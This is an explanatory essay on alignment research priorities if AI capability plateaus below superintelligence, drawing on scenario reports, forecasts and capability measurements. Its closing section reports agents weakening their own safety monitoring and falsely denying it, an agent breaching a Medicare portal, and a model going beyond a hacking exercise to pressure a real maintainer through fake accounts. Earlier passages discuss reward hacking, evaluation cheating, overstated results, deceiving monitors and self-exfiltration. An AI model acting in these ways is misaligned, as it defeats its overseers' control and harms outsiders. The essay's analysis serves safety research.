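# What alignment research should prioritize if AI capability plateaus below superintelligence

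## What a plateau below superintelligence would look like

AI alignment research aims to get AI systems to pursue what their developers, users and society intend. Much of it looks ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and to a takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence driven largely by AI doing AI research. In a plateau, the abilities of the best AI systems would instead stop rising, or nearly stop, somewhere below superintelligence for a period of years. People who fund, direct or do alignment research would then face different problems, and they have to plan for them now without knowing whether a plateau will happen. As of December 2026, progress is fast, and a plateau is a real possibility but not the expected outcome.

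AI capability can plateau before or after reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) defines as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. The same document advises policymakers not to fixate on that threshold, since AI could transform society well before reaching it.

Five problems carry over into a plateau:

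- Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend. The extreme case appears in the UK scenario "Take-Off", where a leading system picks up goals during training that set it against human control, and hides them from its operators.
- Unreliability is a failure of consistency: the system can do the task, but does not do it on every try, under changed conditions or over a long job. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it lost track of its instructions has made a mistake, with no aim of its own behind it.
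- Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance to run frauds or break into networks. The system may be doing exactly what its user asks.
- Failures among many agents arise when AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, deal with one another. Each can behave acceptably alone while the group settles into a price cartel or passes one agent's error down the line.
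- Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. No system has to misbehave for this to happen: in another of the UK scenarios people nominally in charge of teams of agents simply override them less and less.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts risks more coarsely, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. People choosing research need to distinguish these two, because repeated testing will expose a system that errs at random, but a system that can tell a test from real use may pass every test and then behave differently.

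### Level, length and cause

Alignment research priorities depend on the level at which AI capabilities plateau, how long the plateau lasts, and what caused it.

The level of the plateau determines whether people can check what AI produces. If the best systems can do four hours' worth of programming under close guidance, a senior engineer can read all of it before it goes into use. But nobody could read everything produced by a company running hundreds of systems that each do work that would take a person a week, so research on how to oversee work that no human has read would become a higher priority.

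The length of a plateau affects which research is worth funding. A research programme that needs eight years to learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings would not finish within a three-year plateau, and the money would probably do more good in monitoring the models already in use. Fifteen years is enough time to finish the programme and apply the results, but also enough for somebody to invent a new way of building AI, so a long plateau can end abruptly. The Government Office for Science, looking ahead to 2040, suggests that slow progress could make institutions more likely to be caught out by a sudden breakthrough.

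A plateau may be technical, caused by limits of method, data, computing power or money, or it may be a ceiling imposed by law, treaty or commitments among developers. If good training data has run out, no developer can build a stronger model, so nobody has to verify that they have refrained. Under an agreed ceiling some developer could build one, so somebody has to track chips and inspect training runs, and the techniques for doing so need research of their own. The cause also affects the research budget. In the UK scenario "Slow Burn", a market correction arrives in 2028, and investment cuts constrain safety research along with everything else. A treaty, by contrast, might well bring in public money.

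### The published scenarios

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) gives the most exact description of the capability levels at which AI might plateau. It describes four scenarios, based on evidence up to October 2025, and assigns them no probabilities. In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have broad knowledge but still hallucinate, they lose coherence on longer tasks, their memory is limited to keeping notes, and they need people to provide detailed prompts, context and review. In "Progress Slows", the best systems are useful assistants that correct some of their own errors and reason at a researcher's level in mathematics and science, but they remain weak at learning new skills after deployment.

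The OECD paper quantifies both the stall and the slowdown by task length, meaning the time a human expert would need for a task that the AI completes more than half the time. For the stall, it doubles the lengths measured in 2025. For the slowdown, it extends past growth, but with each doubling taking 30% longer.

| Kind of task | Progress Stalls, 2030 | Progress Slows, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
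| Scientific reasoning | 1 day | over 1 month |
| Mathematical reasoning | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Driving without human intervention | 3 hours | 10 hours |
| Web navigation | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Computer use | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Simulated robotics | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

"Progress Slows" is not strictly a plateau, because abilities go on rising until 2030. It is useful as the next level up.

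None of the five UK scenarios, published in June 2026, describes an outright stall. "Slow Burn" has the lowest capability score, one out of five, but even that score stands for systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026, and AI gets further than in the OECD's stall scenario. Progress slows only after 2028, because of shortages of computing power and specialised data and the limits of current designs. By 2030 AI outperforms experts in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It writes nearly all code and completes tasks in those fields that would take an experienced person days. On well-defined office work it matches a competent assistant. Skilled people remain better at open-ended tasks, original insight, negotiation and decisions that depend on values, and AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

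The "Plateau" scenario in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets a much lower ceiling. Developers exhaust the high-quality data on the internet, and synthetic data proves a poor substitute. Agents trained against automatic checkers learn to trick them instead of mastering the task, a failure known as reward hacking. Models do well on narrow problems with clear right answers but lose track during long workflows. Developers keep compressing the best models into smaller and cheaper versions, until capable ones run on phones.

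Two of these sources include scenarios that differ in who has the technology. In the UK's "Open Frontier", AI has the same abilities as in "Slow Burn", but open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, have nearly caught up with closed ones. Its security score is two, compared with four for "Slow Burn". CFG has two endings. In "A bright winter", a last enormous training run disappoints, defences hold, and AI becomes an ordinary tool. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds, an open-weight developer matches it four months later, and a research collective removes the safeguards. Automated attacks then overwhelm small firms and municipal governments. The UK pair is better for judging the effect of wider access, because AI's abilities are the same in both scenarios, whereas CFG's darker ending also requires a better model. All four scenarios are narratives built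 from assumptions, so they can show how wider access might matter but not how much.

### What a stall in December 2026 would freeze

AI has already passed most of these levels. CFG had progress flattening by late 2026. The OECD's four-hour figure for software was out of date before the paper appeared in February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls that in mid-January the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time at software tasks of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months later, measured about twelve hours, though with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

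Those measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published a new round in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The OECD's software figure for 2030 in "Progress Slows" is two days. A working week is about two and a half times that if the OECD means working days, and slightly less than that if it means 48 hours of labour. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematics problem open since 1991.

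Task length is an imperfect measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The growth in time horizons in 2026 lies above the flat range, which suggests that it reflects real gains in ability, but the human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates.

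A bigger difficulty is that one number cannot describe systems this uneven. METR's November round included tasks that call for judgment, such as designing evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Its staff considered none of the models' designs good enough, though Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came close. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggests that abilities are uneven because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, works well where software can check the answer and poorly where success is vague or slow to confirm.

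Ordinary work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six and nine hours. Both sets of figures are uncertain, because the higher ones are converted from a general capability index and the lower ones depend on which work employees choose to hand over. Still, today's AI can complete checkable software tasks about a week long with 50% success, but messy company tasks of perhaps only a quarter of an hour with 80% success.

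If progress stalled now, AI would stay roughly as it is today. Given a clear goal and an automatic way to check the result, the system often finishes software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and it can find proofs that eluded mathematicians for decades. Its owners can run many copies of it, separately or in teams. Given a vague goal in a real workplace, it soon needs a person's help. It is poor at designing research that specialists would want to use. It learns little that lasts from the jobs it does, because most of what it picks up stays in notes or in the text it can process at one time. It also has odd gaps. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed counting the objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long workflows among the tasks that leading systems got wrong. The nearest match in the published scenarios is a variant of the OECD's stall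 called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI becomes strong at coding and mathematics but not at other work. However, today's agents can chain tasks together over long periods and the OECD's narrow tools cannot, so a research plan that relies on a person supervising every step would suit the OECD's scenario but not this one.

### Diffusion after the frontier stops

The OECD compares a stall in AI capability to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Air travel kept growing after that. Hobbs and colleagues likewise describe adoption and new applications continuing after the best AI systems stop improving. This spread of an existing ability to more users, cheaper systems and more uses is called diffusion.

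AI adoption still has a lot of room to grow. Bengio and colleagues note that coding assistants reached most developers within one to four years of release, but medical AI that already matches human diagnosticians in research settings often needs another three to five years for approval, integration and training. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and infrastructure to adopt AI at all. At the start of 2026, more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than a tenth did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

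Diffusion also makes a plateau less clear-cut, because people can keep doing more with AI after the underlying models stop improving. The Government Office for Science expects that even after a significant slowdown, companies could get more out of AI by finding new ways to integrate it and turn it into products. A model with fixed parameters does more once engineers give it better tools, better records of past work and other agents to check its output.

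The harm from AI can keep growing with use even if its capability stays fixed. An agent that goes badly wrong once in ten thousand tasks does so about once a day at ten thousand tasks a day, and about a thousand times a day at ten million. Misuse grows as capable models become cheap enough for anyone to run, and agents interact more often as more firms deploy them. People also lose more influence as they hand over more work, which they can keep doing for decades even if the systems never improve.

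## Estimating how likely a plateau is and recognising one

AI progress could stop for some years, continue at about its present pace, or speed up into a takeoff. Much of the evidence people cite for a plateau only counts against a takeoff, and fits steady progress just as well. Forecasters tend to predict when powerful AI will arrive, and rarely whether progress will pause first, so anyone estimating the probability of a plateau has to rely on evidence collected for other purposes.

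### Reasons to expect a plateau

The simplest reason to expect a plateau is that developers may run short of data and money. Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes an expert panel's assessment of the field every five years, most recently in November 2026. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power, produced the main advances of the past five years, but that new high-quality data is getting scarce and computing power for the best models costs too much. The panel also found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns, which matters because investors have to keep paying for the chips. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* cites some projections that high-quality human text will run out between 2026 and 2032.

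The panel expects developers to turn to better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and it did not conclude that progress will stop. It also concluded that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

The effect of a money shortage on AI progress can be estimated from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind. It splits the growth behind AI progress into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same computing power go about three times as far. Together these give roughly elevenfold growth a year, which the report rounds down to ten. If investment held steady instead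 of growing, the other two factors would still give 4.5-fold growth. The real figure would probably be lower, because finding better algorithms requires experiments that need chips. Genewein and colleagues think the present pace could last until at least the end of the decade, but that current methods might equally well reach their limits by then.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that AI's help with AI research will not lead to runaway improvement. Better AI helps researchers find the next improvement, but each one is harder to find than the last because they have already found the easy ones. Improvement sustains itself only if the help outweighs the growing difficulty. Otherwise each round brings less than the one before, and progress continues only with more money, chips and people. Naam estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger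 just to sustain itself. This is an argument against a takeoff, but he still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he allows that he may join the many forecasters who underestimated it. He wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, and less than six weeks later METR published evidence of acceleration.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, of whether models can come up with the innovations AI research needs. The researchers picked a recent training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the paper on the technique to find an innovation that improved performance as much. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and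 their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The models also overstated their success. The test covers a single innovation, and it measures research that AI does from start to finish without people. It doesn't measure how much AI speeds up researchers who choose the ideas themselves and hand over the rest.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the broadest forecast, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives such a wide interval partly because well-informed experts disagree, and none of them can be confident that the others are wrong. Many of those experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. When Ord wrote,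 Daniel Kokotajlo, known for expecting powerful AI soon, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but an 80% interval from 2027 to beyond 2050.

Steady progress could also take until 2038, so a late date does not require a plateau. But Ord's interval leaves a 10% chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. Progress at present rates could hardly take that long, so he must be giving some weight to a long stall or something like one. His forecast predates this autumn's evidence, and Kokotajlo has since moved his dates much earlier.

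### Reasons to expect progress to continue

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

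Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the rate of the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it within the next year.

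These results have large gaps. They cover well-specified tasks at one company, scores on some benchmarks are close to the maximum, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. This uncertainty matters less for the question of a plateau, because every figure in the range is above 1. METR does not know how much faster progress has become, but none of these analyses shows it slowing.

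The Epoch test and METR's estimate seem to conflict because they measure different things. METR's estimate describes the speed-up of people working with AI. METR also found that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how large that speed-up would have to be. AI improves through bigger training runs and better methods. If each supplied half the growth and training runs grew no faster than before, methods would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the improvement in methods. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, output rises with the square root of labour,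 so labour has to speed up by four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. That is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

A plateau could follow from the same reasoning. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Once that help stops growing, progress slows again.

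The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", drew the opposite conclusion. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI by itself has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. The team's members all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

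Lifland and colleagues use several methods, which predict that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them extrapolate recent data from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, much of the forecast fails too. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and say the modelling may contain errors.

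The Epoch Capabilities Index is public, and it is rising too. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were tied for first place. On 11 November, Epoch AI gave the new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months' progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new method can speed up progress for only a while, so the April result alone does not show that the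 acceleration will last.

The evidence for and against a plateau mostly concerns different periods. METR and Epoch AI measured progress over the past year or two, while shortages of data and money would probably slow progress later in the decade. A plateau that began in early 2027 would break sharply from almost everything these groups have measured, but one that began in 2029 or 2030 would contradict only the forecasts.

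### How long a plateau might last

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns the way the brain does, argues that if language models plateau, another method could later go further. He cites the brain as evidence that such methods exist. People plan flexibly, breaking large goals into smaller ones, and learn well from reward, which engineers have spent decades trying to get machines to do. Effort does not guarantee quick discovery. For example, Judea Pearl published belief propagation, an efficient way of calculating with probabilities, in 1982, and Byrnes sees no obvious reason why nobody had published it in 1962.

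Byrnes pointed out that language models had succeeded largely without reinforcement learning, but developers have since made it central to training them, so existing methods have closed part of the gap he described. Critics also object that progress usually comes from many small improvements, and Genewein and colleagues agree that such improvements account for most past gains in efficiency. This makes a sudden leap out of a plateau less likely, but the plateau could still end gradually, because small improvements to a new method can add up until it overtakes the old one.

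So the useful forecast is the chance of a plateau that lasts 5, 10 or 20 years. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a plateau begins before 2030, though none of the sources above derives a figure. Ord notes that nine years ago there were no large language models and no transformers, the design they run on. If a change of that size happens about once a decade, a plateau has roughly a 10% chance of ending in any given year. If such changes are much rarer, the yearly chance might be 3%.

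| Yearly chance that a plateau ends | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 2% |

People who agree on the chance that a plateau will begin can thus differ more than fourfold on the chance that it will last twenty years. The yearly chance of the plateau ending would not stay constant in practice. A collapse in funding would lower it, and large teams of AI agents searching for new methods would raise it.

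Ord gives even odds that transformative AI arrives by 2038, so he can give at most a 50% chance to a stall at today's level that lasts until then. His figure for a stall must be lower, because that 50% also includes slow but steady progress.

### Signs of a plateau and how they mislead

A flat capability index is the most obvious sign of a plateau, but an index also flattens when models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) says that AI capability "is not plateauing", and cites a coding benchmark on which scores went from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. That benchmark has almost no room left to show further progress. An index can also overstate progress if developers train their models to do well on the tests. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on work that Epoch's staff do, by the standards they apply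 to people, and the leading models averaged 65%. Tasks like these are slow to grade but are a good check on an index that has stopped moving.

The length of tasks that AI can complete is an attractive second measure because it has no maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a length of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. However, the twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is so uncertain that the measure could fail to show whether a successor was several times better or no better at all. Cheating makes this worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs and used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, and its result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Evaluators could mistake more cheating for progress, or mistake real progress for a stall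 if they count every instance of cheating as a failure. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

Returns on larger training runs test the scaling argument more directly. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power and gets a barely better model, that is strong evidence of a limit. But outsiders seldom know how much computing power a run used, and a single run can fail because of a bug or a bad choice of data. An unusually good result can also mislead. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos might owe its performance to a jump in training compute too large to repeat. And if developers get more from letting a model reason for longer, AI can keep improving after larger training runs stop helping. Disappointing runs at several companies,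 with no offsetting gains from reasoning, would be much more convincing evidence of a plateau than a single disappointing run.

Investment is a weak indicator of capability. A bubble can burst while models are still improving, and companies that have contracted for data centres may go on building them for years after a stall. Revenue is no better, because it can rise throughout a plateau as more people adopt existing models. The economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports historically fast revenue growth and record spending on computing power, which are consistent with either a boom or a bubble. Investment is more useful as an early warning, because a sharp fall should slow growth in computing power a year or more later.

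AI's measured effect on the speed of research would show whether a takeoff is getting closer, but no single method measures it well:

- Controlled trials can understate the effect. In METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), staff call their own trial of software developers unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up.
- Self-reports can overstate it. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. METR has some doubts about the size of even those answers.
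- Counts of output can overstate it further. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* the company admits that this almost certainly exaggerates the gain in productivity.

Research can also speed up while progress stays flat if each new idea takes proportionally more work to find. A rising speed-up therefore does not rule out a plateau.

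All the public signs of a plateau could mislead, because the best models may not be public. A company might hold a model back for safety or commercial reasons, or because a government asks it to, and public scores would then level off while its researchers used something better. The twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff report comes from internal models. Outsiders can also be slow to learn about such models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with access to private data judged it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research, but the review was not published until November, almost four months later. Anyone relying on public scores should look for findings from outside evaluators with that kind of access before treating half a year of flat scores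 as a plateau.

### Updating on six flat months

It helps to decide in advance what would count as flat. The Epoch index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about seven every six months, so a gain of less than two points in six months could count as flat.

Suppose a funder later puts the chance that a plateau has already begun at 20%, and six flat months follow. The funder judges that six flat months would have an 80% chance of occurring during a plateau and a 10% chance otherwise, since they can also result from a chance gap between releases. Out of 1,000 situations like this, 200 would be plateaus, and 160 of those would show six flat months. Of the other 800, 80 would too. So 160 of the 240 situations with six flat months would be plateaus, and the funder should raise the estimate from 20% to 67%.

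Nearly everything depends on how often flat spells occur without a plateau:

| Chance of six flat months without a plateau | Chance of a plateau after seeing them |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 29% |

The funder can estimate that chance by counting how many six-month periods since 2023 would have met the threshold. The estimate should be higher if benchmark scores are close to their maximum or if companies are holding models back.

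A second flat half-year would raise the probability of a plateau from 67% to 94% if the two periods were independent, but they rarely would be. If one company is withholding its best model, or the index has no hard questions left, both periods will be flat for the same reason. The funder would learn more from switching to new tasks or getting access to internal results than from waiting another six months.

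Correctly recognising a plateau does not show how long it will last. If there is a 67% chance that a plateau has begun and a 10% chance each year that a new method ends it, the chance that it lasts at least five years is about 39%, falling to 23% for ten years and 8% for twenty.

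## Which misalignment problems remain at or below human level

A plateau would weaken the usual argument that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, because several of its premises assume abilities well beyond those of people. In this argument, an AI system has aims its developers did not intend. People do not notice, either because they cannot judge its work well enough or because it deceives them. Developers have only one chance to get it right, and if they fail, the system gains so much power that nobody can stop it.

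| Premise | What disappears under a plateau | What weakens | What stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People cannot judge its work | A gap in ability that keeps widening | The difficulty of work that experts can learn to check | Work that is too plentiful to read or has no agreed standard |
| It deceives people and nobody catches it | Deception far beyond human understanding | Its advantage over monitors, which can keep improving | Recognising tests, and reasoning that leaves no written trace |
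| There is only one chance | The untested leap to superintelligence | Most failures, which developers can study and fix | Irreversible failures, and flaws that all copies share |
| It gains decisive power | Inventions and strategies that no human could match | Takeover by a single system | Large numbers of copies, and power that people hand over |

### The premises without superintelligence

Overseers already struggle to judge the work of systems that outperform them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind research plan for preventing severe harm from AI, gives the example of a person trying to rate a move by the Go program AlphaGo. Under a plateau, this gap in ability would stop growing, and specialists would have years to learn a system's typical mistakes and build tools to check for them. Mathematics is an easier case, because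 software can verify a formal proof even if no human could have found it.

But there would still be too much work for people to check. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each producing as much as one employee, and checking the work takes a person a tenth as long as doing it. The company needs 100 full-time reviewers, and it will be tempted to hire only ten. More time also does little to help people check work that experts disagree about, such as research strategy.

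Deceiving people does not take superhuman ability, as human fraudsters show. A system only has to evade the monitor watching it. Under a plateau, developers could improve their monitors every year while the system's ability stayed fixed. But many monitors are AI models too, so the best one might be no more capable than the system it watches. Shah and colleagues also warn that a monitor could itself be misaligned and withhold what it detects.

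The idea that developers have only one chance was losing support even without a plateau. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* attributes this to AI's development through many successive versions, which lets developers adjust their safeguards. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues there that developers can fail many times and still be fine, because new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one model to gain a decisive advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, still fears that there is too little time for such adjustments, but a plateau would provide that time.

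Some failures would still be irreversible. For example, nobody can recall a model that has copied itself onto outside computers. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so a thousand copies might all react the same way to the same rare trigger, whereas a thousand employees are very unlikely to all turn dishonest at once.

A single human-level system could hardly seize decisive power, but Shah and colleagues argue that automating human abilities and running them at much greater scale and speed could lead to results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. Ten thousand copies of a system with a skilled person's ability, each working ten times as fast as that person, would supply as much labour as 100,000 people working around the clock, or more than 400,000 people working forty hours a week.

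How much those copies could achieve depends on the task. Searching a million programs for security flaws can be divided into separate jobs, and a machine can often confirm each flaw. Taking over a country can't be divided that way, because each step depends on how people reacted to the last. Feedback is also slow, and copies with the same poor judgment may all make the same mistake. Even in AI research, computing power can limit what extra labour achieves. On Cotra's assumptions, a hundredfold increase in labour with fixed computing power raises output only tenfold. The copies would also run on chips that somebody owns and exchange messages that somebody can record.

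Many copies of a model could do severe damage, especially through computer networks, without being able to take over. Human gangs have shut down hospitals with far less labour. The copies would be much more dangerous if people had already given the same model control of payments, power grids and military logistics, and people could do that whatever the model's level of ability.

### What Google DeepMind's plan takes for granted

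Shah and colleagues list "no human ceiling" among their background assumptions. They see nothing in current methods that would stop AI at human level, so they prepare for systems beyond it. Amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge AI, is the priority that depends most on this assumption. In one version, two copies of a model show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. If AI stays at or below human level, an expert with enough time could often find those flaws unaided, and there would be much less reason to study how to oversee vastly superior systems. A more modest kind of amplified oversight would still be useful, because people would need AI to pick out which work deserves their attention.

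Two of the plan's other choices depend on how fast AI advances. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They also think AI research could start to accelerate itself, and that AI might then have to do more of the safety work to keep up. A long plateau would remove both reasons for hurry and leave more time for slower research that the plan recommends but does not cover, including formal methods, the science of deep learning and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals).

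The plan's defences against a model that is already misaligned do not depend on whether AI capability stops at human level. Developers treat the model as an untrusted insider by restricting its access, logging what it does, and passing suspicious cases from a low-compute monitor to a better one.

A plateau would strengthen the "inability" safety case, which argues that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues expected that such arguments might soon stop applying as models improved. Under a plateau, an inability case that holds today would probably still hold in five years, unless better tools or cheaper copies changed what the model could do. This would not help a developer whose model is already too capable for that argument.

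The plan also focuses less on superintelligence than its assumption suggests. It addresses AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later. It also leaves out harms from interactions between agents and ordinary errors by a single AI, which would both matter more if capability plateaued.

### Why experiments on today's models would count for more

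In much alignment research, researchers provoke misbehaviour in an existing model, try a remedy and measure the result. The main objection is that the remedy may fail on a far more capable model. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, expects much to break down once they are superhuman. If far more capable models are never built, the remedy only has to work on the models people already use.

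Evidence about those models would also accumulate. If a model completes N independent test runs without a particular failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/N. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000 at that confidence, they need 300,000 runs without the failure. New models now replace old ones within months, and testers must start again each time. A model that stayed in use for five years would give them time to collect far more runs.

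The formula only works if the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they are not if the model can recognise them. Other problems of transfer would remain. A remedy that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and a model that behaves well for ten minutes may not do so for a week. Developers would also keep retraining models to make them cheaper or adapt them to new jobs, which could change how they behave without making them more capable.

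### Misbehaviour at today's level

AI agents have already acted against their developers' intentions in ways that affected outsiders. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident completely unacceptable.

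In two other cases, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the agents' written reasoning did not hide their attempts to tamper with records or weaken monitoring.

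The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

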